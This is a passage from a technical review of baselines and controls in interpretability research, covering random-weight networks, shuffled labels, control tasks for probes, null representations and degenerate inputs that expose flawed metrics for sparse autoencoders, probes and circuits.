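In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the usual scores for SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions, which correspond to the first three rows of the table above. A fifth version kept the trained weights but replaced the input vectors with fresh noise for every token. Nothing then links a latent's activity to the text, so descriptions of the latents should do no better than chance.

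The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer they examined, with 32 active latents per token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing and detection. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the version with noisy inputs stayed near chance. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise on explained variance and the other reconstruction scores. The versions with matched weights resembled the trained model more than the version from before training did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who used only the untrained weights as a baseline might therefore mistake a difference in scale for learned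 structure.

The description scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. In a model with 1 billion parameters, much smaller SAEs with only four active latents reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their descriptions scored about as well.

Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread across different tokens, did separate trained from random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues summed the activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "papers" and log₂ 8 = 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, because their latents mostly responded to one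 or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "Stark".

High entropy alone doesn't mean that a latent represents something abstract, since entropy was also high in the version with noisy inputs. Only the trained model had a group of high-entropy latents, which fired on many different tokens, that still matched their descriptions. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the lower its description scored. An average description score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for a single word is easy to describe.

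An earlier result appears to contradict this. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared SAEs on a trained and a randomized one-layer transformer and found that the features from the randomized one were much less interpretable. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest model, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew, so the two results may be compatible. But the studies differed in their data, SAEs and scoring, and no experiment has varied only model size across both set-ups.

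How much SAE results differ between trained and random models also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues point out that an earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so a latent that detects the word looks meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from a single token.

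### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomizes part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged, so it tests whether an SAE has to learn the right features to score well on the usual metrics.

The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each data point from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents with 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%.

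Explained variance can be high even when recovery is this low because a few features dominate the data. In this experiment, the features' probabilities of being active were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. The SAEs recovered almost only these common features.

Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (one found only 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can evidently rebuild much of the data from directions that don't match the ones that generated it.

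The second experiment compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with three baselines. The first had a decoder with fixed random directions. The second had a decoder whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

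These pairs make the baselines look stronger than they are, because the best baseline differs between scores:

| SAE (BatchTopK, layer 12) | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons can't show that the scores are equal. The paper recommends looking at the gap for each score rather than giving a single verdict.

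The second baseline is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. But a decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore learn a good deal about the feature. Raising the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small, so the scores don't depend much on the extra freedom. The baseline with a fixed decoder is still the cleaner test, and it lost much more on editing.

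Excluding dead latents can't explain the high interpretability scores, because they made up at most about 1% of any of these dictionaries. The size of the dictionary probably raises the probing scores, because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents and some will match a concept by chance.

The editing score has a degenerate case in which an edit does nothing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit with no effect gets 0 on the first part, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. On Llama, one baseline reached this case when it collapsed during training. Its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was 0.500, which is chance, but its editing score was 0.485. The trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527. In Gemma's layer 19, all the scores were between 0.49 and 0.52. The similar scores at these two layers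 are weak evidence about random features, because the trained SAEs hardly did better than an edit with no effect.

### Maps that solve the task themselves

Causal abstraction tests an explanation more strictly, because it requires changes inside the network to have predictable effects. The explanation is a simple algorithm. For the sentences about Anna and Tom, the algorithm might store the order of the names and then use it to choose the answer. Researchers look for the part of the network's activations that holds the stored value, replace it with the corresponding part from another sentence, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and is ideally 100%.

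The stored value is rarely in a single neuron, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map. The map must be reversible so that they can swap the relevant part and then undo the transformation. Most studies use linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be non-linear, then under fairly mild assumptions a suitable one exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

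Two of the assumptions make this possible. Different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations still identify the whole input. Also, for every possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the network give it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the inputs the swapped parts came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that lead to that answer. Because the map has already computed the answer, the network only has to turn the final activations into an output.

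In practice, flexible maps can also reach perfect accuracy on networks that can't do the task. Maps trained on Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy in every model size tested. Some small models had lower accuracy when fully trained than with random weights. A second task asks whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On this task, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a random network.

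The random baseline shows how much the map contributes. For the largest Pythia model in the study, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, so we can't use its accuracy to tell what the model has learned. A linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. That is better evidence, but linear maps sometimes outperformed the model, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task.

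Testing on sufficiently different data also exposes the problem. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalization should be central to this kind of analysis. A map that memorizes how to treat each name has not found a general variable for word order.

### A significance test with random networks

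A single random network gives only a rough idea of what to expect by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers randomize the network B times, repeat the analysis each time and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model, but no layer was significantly better than 20 randomized versions of the model. Even a random network passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" are enough for a simple probe to do better than guessing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random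 networks. A third experiment tested probes for the locations of places in a Pythia model, against a baseline that kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else. The final layers of the trained model still did clearly better.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, so a layer is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. A single tie raises the p-value to 0.095. Testing 12 layers at once makes it more likely that at least one beats all 20 by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 12, which would require at least 239 random networks.

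The paper attributes false findings to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations often fit the data equally well. If two circuits can each produce a behaviour, either can get a perfect faithfulness score. Beating random networks doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper calls this test a very low bar and recommends also comparing an explanation with serious alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

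The formula handles fallback values well but NaN badly. If a bug gives every network a perfect 1, all 20 random networks tie with the trained one and p = 21/21 = 1, which correctly indicates that the score is uninformative. If the trained network's score or all the random networks' scores are NaN instead, every comparison is false, so the code counts no random network as scoring at least as high, and p = 1/21 = 0.048. A script that doesn't check for NaN would then report a significant result.

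### When a random network deserves its score

A high score for a random network can be correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in their inputs. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few features from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The layer changes the features' directions but not z, so the output is still a sum of a few features. An SAE that finds these features has described the activations correctly.

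Random networks may also add such structure. In experiments with small networks, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs of a random two-layer network than to reconstruct its inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Random networks can also contain useful computations. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left all other weights at their random initial values. These models learned modular arithmetic, decimal addition and checking whether parentheses balance. Since training could only change how the models encoded inputs and outputs, the random layers must already have contained computations that these tasks could use. This doesn't mean that an ordinary random model can add, because it lacks the embeddings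 needed to use those computations. But a metric that detects some algorithmic structure in random layers could be correct.

The baseline therefore only supports conclusions about learning. If an SAE scores equally well on the trained and random networks, its user can't say that training created the features, but can still say that the activations have a sparse description. A trained network may also rely on structure that was there from the start. If a random model already separates the word "not" from other words, training may build a rule for negation on top of this. The latent for "not" would then be part of the trained model's computation even though a random model has one too, and subtracting the random score would hide this. Ablating the latent in the trained model is a better test of whether the model uses it.

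### Dead units that the baseline lacks

A random network can also score much lower than a trained one for a reason unrelated to learned structure. Many units die during training, so a freshly randomized network may have no dead units. Its scores then never depend on the fallback value for dead units, so comparing the two networks can't reveal that the value is wrong.

Suppose a trained layer has six dead units and four live ones. The code gives each dead unit a specialization of 1, while each live unit scores 0.1. In a randomly initialized version of the layer, all ten units are live and each scores 0.1.

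| Layer | Dead units | Mean of live units | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Random, with six units set to zero | 6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The whole difference between the first two rows comes from the fallback value for dead units. The trained layer's live units are no more specialized than random ones. The difference could still be mistaken for strong evidence that training produced specialized units, and it would be significant under the test above if 20 random networks all scored about 0.1. It disappears in the third row, where the random layer has the same number of dead units.

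Whether a random network has dead units depends on its inputs. If the inputs are centred on zero, a ReLU with random weights and no bias is active for about half of them, so the chance that it is off for all of 100 independent inputs is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, as in Norton's Pong agents, about half the units can be dead before training. A baseline that keeps the trained network's biases may also keep some of its dead units, because a strongly negative bias can hold a unit at zero whatever its weights are.

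Heap and colleagues note that loss recovered makes sense only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE. In a made-up example, a random model has a loss of 10.90, and replacing a layer's activations with zeros lowers it to 10.82. An SAE that raises the loss to 10.95 then scores (10.82 − 10.95) / (10.82 − 10.90) = 1.6, which is clipped to a perfect 1.

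Circuits scored by KL divergence have the same problem. An untrained language model may give almost the same probabilities for every text, so even an empty circuit scores close to 0, the perfect score. A circuit in a trained model will usually score worse because it has real behaviour to reproduce. A researcher could conclude that the metric can't distinguish learned circuits from random ones, although the random model had no behaviour to explain. Reporting the number of dead units, the number of undefined scores and the size of each denominator for both networks would reveal all of these cases.

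## Shuffled labels, empty representations and positive controls

A random network may lack the dead units that raise a trained network's score. Label shuffling avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged. Researchers permute the labels among the examples and repeat the analysis, including retraining any probe. Dead units stay dead and each label stays as common as before, but the activations are no longer linked to the labels.

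Suppose again that a layer has six dead units with a fallback score of 1 and four live units that each score 0.5, for a mean specialization of 0.8. If shuffling the labels lowers the live units' scores to 0.05, the mean falls only to (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.62. Reporting 0.62 alongside 0.8 shows that most of the original score does not depend on the labels. A p-value alone would hide this, because 0.8 would still exceed every shuffled score.

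For metrics without labels, researchers can shuffle each unit's activations separately. This preserves how often each unit fires but removes any coordination between units. In the earlier layer where 24 dead units formed a module, every pair of live units had a similarity of 0.2. Independent units that each fire on a third of the inputs have the same similarity, so shuffling could leave Q at about 0.46, which would show that the apparent modules don't depend on coordination between live units.

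### Probes with too few examples

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. Let X be a table with one row per example and one column per unit, and let y be the list of labels. The probe fits perfectly if some weights w satisfy Xw = y. When the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, such weights exist for every y. For three examples with activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the weights are the three labels.

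The rows can be independent only if the activations have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. A dead unit adds no dimension because its column is all zeros, so a layer with 4,096 units, 4,000 of them dead, has at most 96.

Classification is even easier, because the weighted sum only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. If the examples have no special alignment, a linear probe can perfectly separate half of all two-class labelings when there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The share falls abruptly around this point. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate about 98% of all labelings of 8,000 examples, but almost none of 9,000.

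A perfect score on the training examples is therefore meaningless in this range. Shuffling the labels exposes the problem because the probe fits the shuffled labels perfectly too. Testing on held-out examples also exposes it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports results for 1,272 probes, each a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units. On the training data, 591 of them ranked the correct answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time. On new data, 165 of those 591 did so at least half the time, and the other 426 (72%) did so less than 10% of the time.

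*To See or To Please* (2026) combines random labels with held-out data. The researchers took activations from three vision-language models for 1,000 inputs, reduced them to 128 dimensions and randomly assigned each input a label of 0 or 1. The probes' mean accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53. On real tasks, such as telling real images from noise, the same type of probe reached at least 0.99. The random-label results rule out the concern that the probes could separate any two groups of inputs.

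### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which raises the score that chance alone can produce. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for correctness in medical question answering. Their AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 in the best layer. If the real scores also come from the best layer, the smallest gap between real and shuffled labels is about 0.09 rather than 0.22.

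Shuffling the labels can't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure. If correct answers tended to be shorter, a probe could rely on length. Shuffling would still reduce that probe's score to chance, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length.

*Excess Separability* (2026) addresses both problems in a test of whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. It calculates the probe's accuracy minus the nuisance variables' accuracy at each layer, then takes the largest difference. It repeats the whole calculation, including the choice of layer, for every shuffle, so the real and shuffled scores benefit equally from that choice. It computes the p-value with the same formula as the significance test with random networks.

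Repeating the shuffled-label control takes little compute for linear probes trained by least squares, because their predictions are the labels multiplied by a fixed matrix, which can be reused for every shuffle. Running 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model takes seconds on a laptop, by the paper's estimate. Researchers have to refit logistic regression probes after every shuffle.

A permutation test can also be degenerate. With three examples in each of two classes, there are only 20 ways to arrange the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. With a single class, all arrangements are identical and the p-value is 1, which is correct because the data can't be used to test anything.

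### Control tasks

Testing on held-out examples can expose a probe that memorizes individual examples, but not one that memorizes a label for each word. A probe for parts of speech might learn that "dog" is a noun and apply this to new sentences, even if the activations contain no grammatical information beyond each word's identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this kind of memorization.

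"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it for every occurrence of the word. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Unlike labels shuffled among individual occurrences, these labels stay the same in new sentences, so a memorizing probe does well on held-out data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

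The table shows results for 45 part-of-speech tags and ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are small networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
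| Linear, second layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The larger MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better on the control task, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorization. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second, perhaps because it makes individual words easier to recognize, but the second had higher selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity, while a much smaller hidden layer did.

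Constant activations normally produce a selectivity close to zero. A probe that can't distinguish its inputs always predicts the most common label, and Hewitt and Liang sampled the control labels with about the same frequencies as the real ones. The exact distribution matters for degenerate inputs, although Hewitt and Liang considered it unimportant. If the most common real tag covered 14% of words and the most common control label only 6%, constant activations would have a selectivity of 8 points.

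*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes. The best strategy on a control task is to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for unknown words, which is a different skill from tagging real sentences.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Activations that identify words clearly also make the control task easier, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation.

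Researchers now use the term "control task" for more than one procedure. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring each word to keep the same label. The right procedure depends on the shortcut researchers want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two such procedures. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position.

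One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which tested how well the probe could recognize positions. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis had a higher AUC with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain their success. The shuffling control would be uninformative at positions where every state succeeded or every state failed, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

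### Networks trained on wrong labels

Researchers can also change the labels before they train the network itself. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data with 5%, 10% or 30% wrong labels and scored their saliency maps. Fidelity, which measures how well a map predicts the effect of hiding pixels, hardly changed. This doesn't count against the metric, because a map can accurately describe what a bad classifier does. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible.

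Two new scores did fall. One measures whether maps for the same image stay similar when the training data change slightly. The other, relative consistency (ReCo), measures whether maps differ more when one of two classifiers is wrong than when both are right. For a distance threshold γ, it is

ReCo = max over γ of (P + R − 1),

where P is the share of distances up to γ that come from pairs of correct classifiers, and R is the share of distances above γ that come from pairs with one wrong classifier. The ideal value is 1.

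When γ equals the largest observed distance, no distances lie above it, so R is 0/0. If code replaced this with 1, ReCo could never fall below the share of all pairs in which both classifiers are right. If that share were 90%, even random maps would score at least 0.9. Fel and colleagues report values as low as 0.02, so their code evidently doesn't do this, but a new implementation could.

### Representations without information

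A null representation contains no information about what the metric is supposed to find. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) used one to test identifiability metrics, which measure how well a representation recovers the true factors behind the data. They replaced the representation with uniform random numbers, so every metric should have returned about 0.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different unit of the representation, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation. Of the 62 papers the researchers reviewed, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. MCC did worst in the test. The next table shows its scores when there were as many units as factors. The theoretical values listed with those scores are consistent with ten units, which would put the number of samples between 10 and 100.

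| Units divided by samples | Samples, for ten units | MCC of random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | about 0.95 |

MCC is high because it selects the largest of many chance correlations. With m units and n samples, the largest correlation for a factor is about √(2 ln m / n), which approaches zero as n grows.

However, selection alone can't explain all of these scores. With 20 samples, the highest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.4, not 0.83. The correlations may have been calculated on a held-out fifth of the samples, a split that the paper describes for metrics with a trained predictor. This is a guess, but it would roughly fit the scores, because correlations across only four samples are often strong by chance.

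Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of units, m, exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, n. Their formula doesn't support this as a general rule, because it depends on the logarithm of m. With 4,096 units and 400 samples, m/n is about 10 but the formula gives only 0.20. With 8,192 samples, m/n is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.05. The number of samples matters much more than the ratio. Calculating a null score for the same m and n is safer than using either rule.

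DCI's disentanglement score was moderately too high in small samples and close to zero in large ones. Small samples are risky because of how the score is calculated. If the probe by chance uses a single unit to predict a single factor and ignores the rest, that unit has all the importance and the overall score is a perfect 1. If the probe ignores every unit, the score is 0/0. A null representation can therefore be a degenerate input for DCI.

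R² performed best, staying near 0 at every combination of sizes. It is computed on held-out data, so a probe can't raise its score by fitting noise. But R² doesn't distinguish between a representation where each unit represents one factor and one where all the factors are mixed together, and the researchers found that it needs about 500 samples when the representation is a nonlinear function of the factors.

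A metric with a low null score can still be invalid in other ways. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.9 and two units each contain the sum of both. The units don't separate the factors at all, but each correlates with each factor at √((1 + 0.9) / 2) = 0.97. This correlation wouldn't fall with more data, and testing the metric on random numbers wouldn't reveal the problem. MCC also gives a perfect score of 1 to a representation that contains one of ten independent factors and nothing about the other nine, because it scores only matched pairs. R² for the same representation is about 0.1.

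The paper's checklist recommends comparing every score with the score of a random or constant representation, but one can't replace the other. A random representation shows how high a score can get by chance, while a constant one shows what the code does when a correlation is undefined.

### Random circuits and dictionaries

For circuits, the equivalent of a null representation is a random set of connections. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 sequence-copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a weak test, because the random sets didn't have to form connected paths. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of all connections, so the chance that a random set would contain any particular path of three connections is 0.028³, or about 1 in 45,000.

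A second, more informative comparison in the same study started with the connections shared by circuits for rare and common words, which already solved part of the task. Adding connections found only for words of a certain frequency raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Random dictionaries give a baseline for testing whether SAEs trained from different random starts find the same features. Researchers match each latent in one SAE to the most similar latent in another, so chance matches raise the score, as they do with MCC. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine similarity of about √(2 ln 16,384 / 768) = 0.16. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, the similarity between briefly trained SAEs was within 1.5%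 of the value for random dictionaries, although their reconstruction scores seemed to have stopped improving. Longer training increased the similarity.

Random latents from the same dictionary provide a baseline for testing whether a latent matters to the model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examined a small network that forecasts implied volatility, a measure of expected price swings. Five groups of concepts appeared consistently across training runs. When the researchers patched individual latents, only one group had a larger effect than random latents, 4.49 times as large. Probes could still read four other quantities from the SAE, with an R² of 0.27 to 0.49. The SAE therefore represented information that the patching test did not show the network using.

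Dead latents could make a baseline built from random latents too low. If 80% of the random latents were dead, patching those would do nothing, and the average baseline effect would be a fifth of its value for live latents. An ordinary latent would then seem to have five times the baseline effect. To avoid this, the random latents should fire about as often as the ones under test.

### When the baseline fails

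Reblitz-Richardson's paper is mainly about calibrating baselines. One of its tests is whether a direction in activation space belongs to a certain subspace. The score is the proportion of the direction's length that lies in the subspace, from 0 to 1. The baseline is the score of random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations.

A direction is considered to stand out if it scores above the 95th percentile of random directions. This threshold was 0.26 in OLMo-3 but 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, where massive activations made nearly all random directions alike. In Qwen, a direction that scored 0.85 would look like chance even if it belonged to the subspace. A threshold this high is a warning sign, but readers see it only if a paper reports it alongside the p-value or verdict.

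Rescaling each dimension to the same variance largely solved this. It raised Qwen's participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use, from 1.0 to 39. In one case, however, rescaling led to the opposite conclusion from removing the largest dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson took this to mean that no baseline correction would help and that the measurement had to be taken at a different position or with a different prompt format.

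In OLMo-3, a positive control failed at one position in the prompt. Directions that should have belonged to the subspace scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for random directions. The activations there had a participation ratio of only 14.7, so a three-dimensional subspace contains about 3/14.7 of a typical random direction's squared length, which gives a score of √(3/14.7) = 0.45. Because the test couldn't distinguish known members from random directions, a low score for any other direction was no evidence that it lay outside the subspace.

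A threshold can also fail if it is one-sided. One such rule had no upper limit, so it accepted a breakdown that accounted for 305% of a signal. The breakdown had omitted a normalization step that OLMo-3 applies before adding each block's output. Including this step reduced the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999, and the revised rule requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The revised rule would still miss the error if the code capped the ratio at 1 before checking it.

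The asymmetry score of 1.0 had a confidence interval of zero width because one of the two conditions produced 0 changes in 7 trials. The 43% upper limit for the true rate comes from the approximation 3/n. An exact calculation gives 35%, since (1 − 0.35)⁷ is about 0.05.

All this evidence comes from one research program, and each failure occurred in only one or two of four models. The paper includes only failures that someone noticed, so it can't show how many the checks missed. Reblitz-Richardson also describes an error in an earlier publication, where differences in activation scale inflated a ratio between layers from about 2 to between 7 and 15. The error was found after publication through a fresh rereading, not through one of the recommended checks.

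### Positive controls for negative results

A positive control is most useful when a study finds nothing. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words looked different but performed the same function. Their tests might have failed to detect a real difference, so they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after the other.

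Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated components directly and confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. The usual analysis then found differences in both structure and function. This shows that the tests can detect large differences, but they may still miss small ones. For the original models, the researchers separately estimated that the smallest accuracy advantage they could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model.

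A positive control can't expose a metric that always returns 1, because 1 is the expected result. The control needs to be paired with a case where the effect is absent.

### Testing the metric directly

The simplest way to find fallback values is to give the metric degenerate data and check that it returns "undefined". This takes a few lines of code and doesn't need a trained network.

| Test data | Required result | Error it would catch |
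|---|---|---|
| All activations are 0 | Undefined | A perfect score for dead units |
| All activations are 0.1 | Undefined | A check for zeros instead of zero variance |
| All labels are the same | Undefined | Perfect selectivity with only one class |
| Clean and corrupted inputs are identical | Undefined | Perfect faithfulness for every circuit |
| Half the units are constant | The mean of the live half and the number of units left out | Fallback values in an average |

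Computers can't store 0.1 exactly, so it is a better test value than 1. The calculated mean of many copies may differ slightly from 0.1, which makes the variance tiny instead of zero. Code that checks only for an exact zero would then divide one rounding error by another.

The test should check the reported number, after any averaging and clipping, because clipping can turn a correct NaN into 1. It also has to check for NaN with a dedicated function instead of a comparison.

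If a fixed value is justified, as it can be for two empty outlines, the test should instead require the metric to return that value and a count of how often it occurs.

Makou and colleagues measured whether connections found for one word frequency also helped with others by dividing the gain in accuracy on the other frequencies by the gain on the original one. With zero ablation, both gains were 0.001 in Pythia-1b. Dividing these rounded values would give 100%, the result expected if the connections were equally useful for all frequencies. They instead marked the ratio as undefined whenever the gain on the original frequency was below 0.01.

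### Which baseline exposes which artifact

In the table below, "tested" marks entries with experimental support. The others are reasoning from the formulas.

| Artifact | Random network | Shuffled labels | Null representation | Constant input | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead units get a perfect fallback value | Misses it if its own units are live | Exposes it, because dead units stay dead | Misses it, because random numbers vary | Exposes it, because the score should be undefined | Misses it if its units are live |
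| A probe has too few training examples | Exposes it if its activations have enough independent dimensions | Exposes it, because the probe fits any labels | Exposes it, because random numbers fit any labels | Misses it, because constants can't fit varied labels | Misses it, because a high score seems correct |
| A probe memorizes words | Exposes it, because each word keeps its own vector (tested) | Exposes it only if each word keeps one random label (tested) | Misses it, because random numbers don't identify words | Misses it, because constants don't identify words | Misses it, because a high score seems correct |
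| A metric selects the best of many chance matches | Exposes it only partly, because real input structure remains | Exposes it, because the number of candidates stays the same | Exposes it (tested) | Misses it, because constants have no chance correlations | Misses it, because a high score seems correct |
| The test data contain one class | Exposes it, because it also scores perfectly | Exposes it, because shuffling changes nothing | Exposes it, because it also scores perfectly | Exposes it if the test includes single-class labels | Misses it if the control has several classes |
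| The corrupted input changes no activations | Exposes it if the clean and corrupted inputs are identical | Doesn't apply to scores without labels | Exposes it if an empty circuit serves as the null | Exposes it if the test includes identical inputs | Misses it if the control's corruption works |
| The score reflects the inputs, not training | Exposes it (tested) | Misses it, because the link between inputs and labels is real | Misses it, because it ignores the inputs | Misses it, because the inputs have no structure | Misses it, because a high score seems correct |
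| The metric can't detect a real effect | Misses it, because a low score seems correct | Misses it, because a low score seems correct | Exposes it if random directions score near the ceiling (tested) | Misses it, because the effect is absent | Exposes it, because a known effect scores too low (tested) |
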